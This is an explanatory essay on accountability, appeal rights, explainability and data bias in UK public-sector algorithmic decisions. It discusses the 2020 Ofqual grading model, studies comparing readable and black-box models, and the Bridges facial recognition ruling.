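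Teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved, and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual's model then predicted a spread of grades for each subject at each school, based on the school's results over the previous three years and adjusted for differences in prior attainment between current and earlier pupils. It assigned these grades to pupils in the order their teachers had ranked them. For small groups, it gave more weight to the teachers' grades, and for the smallest it used them alone. In larger groups, an outstanding pupil at a school that had rarely achieved top grades was therefore unlikely to get one, whatever grade her teachers had submitted.

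About 39% of the A-level grades pupils in England received on 13 August were lower than the ones their teachers had submitted. Four days later, after a public outcry, Ofqual and the government abandoned the model. Pupils got their teachers' grades or the model's, whichever were higher.

The model was statistical and did not use machine learning. Ofqual's staff had specified its rules, so nobody could blame those on the software, which makes the episode a fairly clear test of accountability. The model's simplicity would not exempt it from today's law. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) makes clear that the rules on automated decisions can apply to systems without AI, and the ICO's draft mentions awarding grades as a decision that may have a significant effect. Under that draft, the teachers' rankings would probably count as data entry and Ofqual's work on the model as design. The grades would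 probably have been solely automated decisions unless somebody with the power to change them had reviewed each pupil's result.

Two days after the withdrawal, the Committee on Standards in Public Life called the episode a "high stakes example" of the issues it had anticipated (*Decision-making by algorithm must meet Nolan's tests*, 2020). It acknowledged that fairness was never going to be easy to work out, and that exam authorities had used algorithms to set results for some time, though with better data. But it insisted that "accountability cannot be outsourced to an algorithm" and that senior leaders must answer for any automated decision.

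A week later the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm". Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, resigned on 25 August. The next day the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education, would leave his post early because Johnson wanted new official leadership there. Williamson remained Education Secretary until September 2021.

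So senior leaders answered for the grades only in part, and the officials answered for them more than the minister who had set the aim. The Committee's principle does not settle whether that was right. It places accountability on those who choose to adopt and implement a system, which is clear enough inside a single organisation. Here the minister set the objective and the regulator designed the model to meet it, so each had some grounds for blaming the other. The technology was not complicated, but dividing the work between two institutions still produced the obscured chain of accountability that the Committee had warned about.

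### Appeal and redress

Most pupils got their grades back because the government abandoned the model under political pressure. Someone whose benefit stops because of a payroll quirk cannot count on such pressure and needs a way to challenge the decision alone. The Committee saw no need for a special appeals system for AI. Almost all decisions by public bodies that affect citizens already carry a statutory right of appeal, and people may also be able to use complaints procedures, ombudsmen, internal reviews or, as a last resort, judicial review. In recommendation 14, the Committee asked providers always to tell people about their right to appeal against "automated and AI-assisted decisions" and how to use it.

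The words "AI-assisted" make this broader than data protection law. Under the 2025 Act, an organisation that takes a significant decision by solely automated means must give the person information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These safeguards don't apply if an official was meaningfully involved. A claimant may then have an ordinary right of appeal but never learn that software recommended stopping the payment, which they may need to know to argue that the recommendation was wrong.

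A further exemption lets police and other law enforcement bodies set the safeguards aside for reasons such as protecting an investigation or public security, provided they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The person affected may then never know there was anything to contest. Some secrecy is unavoidable in criminal investigations, but this exemption adds to the existing lack of openness in policing.

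Where the safeguards do apply, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), also a draft, says that whoever reviews a decision should have the authority to change it and should see all the data the system used, along with any new evidence from the person affected. The organisation must respond without undue delay and within a month, though it can take up to two months longer if the case is complex or the person has made several requests. A month is reasonable for many decisions, but it is a long time for someone who has lost their rent money.

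Appeals also correct errors one person at a time, and only for people who complain. The Committee wanted public bodies to be able to trace a bad decision to a system's design, procurement or use, and then fix the fault. The ICO advises organisations to look for a problem in the system if reviewers regularly change its decisions. In the invented case, a successful appeal would restore one man's benefit, but anyone else whose employer paid early that December would still be without theirs unless the department searched its records for them.

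## Explainability and objectivity: whether officials know how a system decides

An official can hardly answer for a decision without knowing how the system arrived at it. The Committee on Standards in Public Life heard that, with some complex forms of machine learning, people cannot tell which variables led to which outcome. It called these systems "black boxes" and used "explainability" to mean how far people can understand a system's decision-making. It concluded that explainable AI was a realistic goal for the public sector.

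### Why the Committee thought black boxes avoidable

Most contributors expected public bodies to use machine learning on data in simple, readable formats, such as demographic records. They said that on such data, a simple model that people can read is about as accurate as a complex one. Reuben Binns, a researcher at the ICO, told the Committee that a public body choosing the simpler model would not "sacrifice that much on accuracy". Neural networks are much harder to follow, but contributors thought public bodies were unlikely to use them soon. Any official who did use one would have to justify putting the need for it above transparency.

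Contributors mostly attributed missing explanations to people's choices. Building explanations into a system can raise its cost, and suppliers may hide how a product works to protect trade secrets. Some thought this "commercial black box" was a greater obstacle than the technology. Companies said they could often make their products more explainable, but public buyers rarely asked. The companies had an interest in blaming the buyers. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation held a similar view, but it was also drawing on conversations with industry.

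If the problem is just that buyers don't ask for explanations, it is easy to fix. The Committee wanted them to consider explainability early and during procurement, yet none of its 15 recommendations mentions explanations. The closest is recommendation 5, which calls for ethical standards in tenders and contracts. In 2021 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport replied that the government had published procurement guidelines and that suppliers had to meet a baseline ethical standard to join its new AI marketplace. These measures are weaker than a contract term requiring a supplier to show how its system reaches a result.

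The Committee did not expect a full explanation of every decision, although half the people in its poll said that an easily understood one would make them more comfortable. A decision that affects someone's rights or access to a service calls for an account of the reasons and the person's circumstances. For a minor administrative decision, a general description of the system may be enough. The Committee also accepted secrecy where an explanation would help people evade detection, such as when a regulator uses a tool to find companies that break the law. The official then has to prove that the harm from disclosure outweighs the benefit.

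This exception justifies withholding an explanation from the person affected, but not from the official. A tax inspector may refuse to tell a company which figures triggered an inspection, but if she doesn't know either, she can't judge whether the trigger was sensible.

### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, partly support the claim about simple data. They found that at least 75% of about 80 public-policy projects listed by the organisation Data Science for Social Good used data arranged in tables. One organisation's projects are not a representative sample, but the figure is consistent with what the Committee heard.

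They also compared models on two policy problems. For one, they used 1,044 records of Portuguese school pupils to predict who would fail, so that schools could offer tutoring. For the other, they used 21,613 house records from King County, Washington, to predict which houses would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide where to inspect. The readable models included logistic regression, which gives each input a weight, and decision trees, which sort cases by a series of questions. The black-box models combined many decision trees.

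| Problem and measure | Best readable model | Best black box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pupils: share of all predictions that were right | 88% | 89% |
| Pupils: share of the top-scoring quarter who did fail | 77% | 77% |
| Houses: share of all predictions that were right | 88% | 89% |
| Houses: share of the top-scoring quarter above the price | 78% | 85% |

Across all predictions, the choice of model made little difference. But the last row matters most to an office that can inspect only a quarter of the houses, or about 5,400. If it chose them with the black box, about 380 more of those houses would really be above the price. "Nearly as accurate" was true on average, but in one of the two problems it was false for the cases on which officials would act.

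More recent comparisons also differ. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from the inputs so a reader can inspect each one. Its accuracy was 0.8430, against 0.8440 for the best complex model. It processed 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the complex model took 19 minutes.

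*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a larger gap, with the black box scoring 0.917 and a readable model 0.900. The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so the black box would rank about 17 more of every 1,000 such pairs correctly.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) as strong evidence against a general trade-off between performance and interpretability. But its own tests on 79 classification datasets found no stable ranking among readable methods, so a department can't look up the best one for its problem. It has to try several on its own data, along with a black box, and measure the gap in performance at the point where it will act.

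People may not understand a readable model either. Bell and colleagues asked 336 people in the United States who worked in education or property to predict what a model would do with a particular pupil or house, and to identify the model's most important input. They did about as well with black boxes as with readable models, and found the readable ones more confusing. Some assumed that the question at the top of a decision tree mattered most, even though they had clear information to the contrary.

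This is a useful warning against treating a printed decision tree as an explanation, but it is weaker evidence that black boxes are harmless. The black box in the user study, a random forest, and the decision tree both scored 78% at identifying expensive houses. Nobody tested how well people understood the model that reached 85%. Being able to predict a system's output is also different from knowing whether that output is well founded. An official might learn that a system usually flags young, single claimants and still be unable to tell one of them whether flagging her was justified.

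A department can instead keep the black box and add a tool that estimates which inputs drove each result. Billa and colleagues warn that such explanations are approximations and may not reflect how the model actually decided. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, however, found that this combination kept the accuracy and lost little of what a readable model would have shown. The paper also reports that reading the output of LIME, a popular explanation tool, in the obvious way reversed every explanation. The researchers caught this mistake during development and wrote a test for it. A department without such a test could make the same mistake and give people reversed explanations.

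### Language models

The prediction that public bodies would not soon use neural networks has proved wrong. Large language models, which generate text, are very large neural networks. In its 2024 follow-up, the Committee on Standards in Public Life reported that the Ministry of Defence had authorised some teams to use publicly available models such as ChatGPT for specific tasks. The ministry was not yet using AI operationally to support decisions, and it acknowledged that how AI learns and makes decisions can be hard to interpret. The government's transparency policy now has rules for Microsoft Copilot, and its repository lists the AI service that helps write children's home inspection reports.

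In a 2023 submission, the Committee conceded that its evidence predated the widespread use of language models and "may no longer be comprehensive". It also restated its 2020 view that the technical obstacles to explanation were small, but did not say whether this view covered language models.

The comparisons of readable and complex models probably don't apply to systems that process free text, because they all concern tables, in which each column has a fixed meaning and can have its own weight. A consultation response has no such columns, and a points system cannot summarise it. Someone can ask a language model for its reasons, but the reply is more text from the same system, and its fluency is not evidence that it describes what produced the first answer.

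When a system writes a summary or draft, officials can partly make up for the lack of an explanation by checking the text against the original documents. This works less well when a model judges whether an application shows genuine hardship, because the official has no correct answer to compare the judgment with. So the Committee's argument still applies to risk scores and similar predictions, but offers little help with systems that read and write text.

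### The disputed right to an explanation

In 2020, data protection law gave people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed about whether this included an explanation of a particular decision. If it did not, a benefits department might comply by saying that its system considers income, household size and payment history, without telling a claimant which of these had counted against her.

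Some legal experts told the Committee that people probably had no legal right to an explanation, because the law mentioned one only in a recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding. The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute argued in draft guidance that Articles 15 and 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation implied the right, since a person needs an explanation to contest a decision. The Committee considered this guidance a sufficient safeguard. It had also relied on ICO guidance as a safeguard against token human checks, but its position was better supported here because administrative law and rights of appeal already gave public bodies a strong incentive to explain their decisions.

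Parliament has since replaced Article 22, so part of the ICO's argument now has to rest on different wording. The safeguards in the 2025 Act support the ICO's practical point because they include a right to contest a solely automated decision. But the duty to give information does not settle how specific that information must be, and claimants must rely on other law for an explanation if AI only assisted the decision about them.

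### How data bias arises

In the Committee's focus groups, most participants thought data bias was a more significant problem than a lack of explanation or human responsibility. Past discrimination is one cause of data bias. For example, a recruitment tool that Amazon developed in 2014 "effectively taught itself that male candidates were preferable". *Public sector equality duty and bias in algorithms* (2020), a post on a UK government blog, called historical inequality in training data the most common explanation for such disparities.

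The Home Office's visa system raised the same concern. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2019 that the department was using an algorithm to stream applications. The Committee pointed out that if officials had previously discriminated against applicants from certain countries, the tool would do so too.

Bias can also arise without prejudice, when the sample leaves people out. A skin cancer diagnosis tool trained only on images of white skin will be less accurate on other skin colours. Collecting more varied images should help. More data does not help in the same way when the records reflect discrimination, because the system just learns the discriminatory pattern more precisely.

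Deleting a characteristic such as ethnicity from the data has a limited effect, because proxies for it remain. Marion Oswald, a legal academic, described a draft tool at West Midlands Police that used the number of times officers had stopped and searched a person, which raised "red flags" about what the count might be a proxy for. Bell and colleagues removed American postcodes from their models, partly because postcodes are strongly correlated with race, even though they had consistently been the most important inputs. A proxy may therefore be what makes a model accurate, which gives a developer a reason to keep it.

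Deletion can even make a system less fair. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation gave the example of predicting reoffending, which is less common among women. Suppose that 1,000 people have identical criminal records, with these invented figures:

| | Men | Women | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Number who reoffend | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Actual rate | 50% | 25% | 45% |
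| Score from a model that ignores sex | 45% | 45% | 45% |

The model overstates the women's risk by 20 percentage points and understates the men's by 5. If a court treats any score above 40% as high risk, it will put all 200 women in that category. A model that took sex into account would put none of them there.

This argument depends on the records being right. Sandra Wachter, of the Oxford Internet Institute, told the Committee that black people in the UK were eight times more likely to be stopped and searched. If closer policing leads to more recorded offences, a model that used ethnicity would treat people worse even though it matched the records better. Whether to include a characteristic therefore depends on why the groups differ, which may not be clear from the data alone.

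A developer who includes sex in a risk tool to avoid overstating women's risk may prompt a legal claim from men. Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool used age, gender and postcode to help custody officers decide who could join a programme that kept people out of court. The AI Law Hub, a site run by discrimination lawyers, thought that men who scored worse because of their sex could claim direct discrimination, and that the force could not defend itself by arguing that the practice was justified. Officials could not have been expected to resolve this alone, which is a good reason for recommendation 3, in which the Committee asked the Equality and Human Rights Commission for guidance on the Equality Act 2010.

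### Knowing how a system is biased

Several experts told the Committee that criticism of biased systems overlooked bias in the people they replace. Simon McDougall of the ICO said that public bodies were "not moving from a beautiful neutral model". Contributors also cited a study in which judges made harsher decisions just before lunch. But that study concerned inconsistency, and a consistent system can still treat one group worse in every case it handles. Bias in a system can also affect cases across a whole country, rather than one official's caseload.

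Their stronger argument was that software makes bias easier to measure. Helen Margetts of the Alan Turing Institute said that machine learning had exposed some bias that had always been there. A department can run thousands of cases through a system and compare the errors for different groups, which it could not easily do with a thousand officials. It can do this without understanding how the system works, but the advantage exists only if someone carries out the test.

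Oliver Buckley, who ran the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, suggested that it should be unacceptable for officials not to know how their system is biased. The Committee adopted much the same rule, saying that public bodies should always know what the bias is and whom it affects most. It said they should then reduce the harm and be prepared to remove a system that persistently produces biased results. It thought a ban on every system with some bias was implausible.

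### The facial recognition case

A court soon applied a similar idea. South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019. Software compared faces from a camera with a watchlist and alerted an officer, who decided whether to intervene. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, challenged the use of the technology with Liberty's support. The High Court ruled for the police in September 2019, and the Committee cited that ruling in its report.

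On 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal unanimously ruled for Bridges on three of his five grounds, according to its *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Press Summary* (2020). The court found that the rules left officers too much discretion over where to use facial recognition and whom to put on a watchlist. It also found that the force's data protection assessment was deficient, and that the force had breached the Equality Act's public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect different groups.

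The High Court had found no breach of the equality duty because nothing suggested in April 2017 that the software might discriminate. The Court of Appeal held that the force should have taken reasonable steps to find out. The Court of Appeal's view is better because a public body that doesn't check for bias will seldom have evidence of it.

In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales* (2020), an expert witness, Dr Jain, said that facial recognition programs can sometimes be biased, but he could not assess the one the police used because the manufacturer would not release the details. The Court of Appeal thought the manufacturer's position might be understandable, but said that a public authority could not delegate its own duty, so the secrecy did not excuse the force. A public body that buys a system whose workings are secret therefore has to test the system itself or have someone independent verify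 it.

Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, described the underlying question as whether the government or the person affected should bear the burden of testing a government algorithm. *Bridges* puts at least the initial burden on government. This is also the practical answer, because a passer-by cannot test software that only the police and their supplier have.

Testing may still be difficult. The software protected people's privacy by automatically deleting the faces it did not match. But a force that keeps only the alerts cannot tell how many people of each ethnicity it scanned, so it cannot calculate how often the software wrongly flags each group. To measure this, it would need a separate trial with faces whose identities it already knows.

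The ruling was narrower than some reactions to it suggested. Liberty's solicitor, quoted in the Law Gazette, said that facial recognition discriminated against people of colour and that the government should ban it. The court had found no clear evidence that this software was biased and considered the use of it proportionate. The chief constable said the judgment pointed to a limited number of policy areas that needed attention. The duty also requires only reasonable enquiry, so it is less demanding than the Committee's rule that officials should always know how their system is biased.

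The Equality and Human Rights Commission did not publish the guidance that might have helped other public bodies until 2022. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport reported in May 2021 that the Commission had held initial meetings in February 2020 and then put the work on hold.

In 2023 the Committee asked 31 public bodies about AI, and 13 replied. The Department for Work and Pensions said it tested its models for bias and reported to Parliament each year on how its data analytics affected protected groups and vulnerable claimants. The Ministry of Defence said it would check training data and rebalance any that was excessively biased. The Committee's summary of the replies describes these procedures but gives no error rates for any group.
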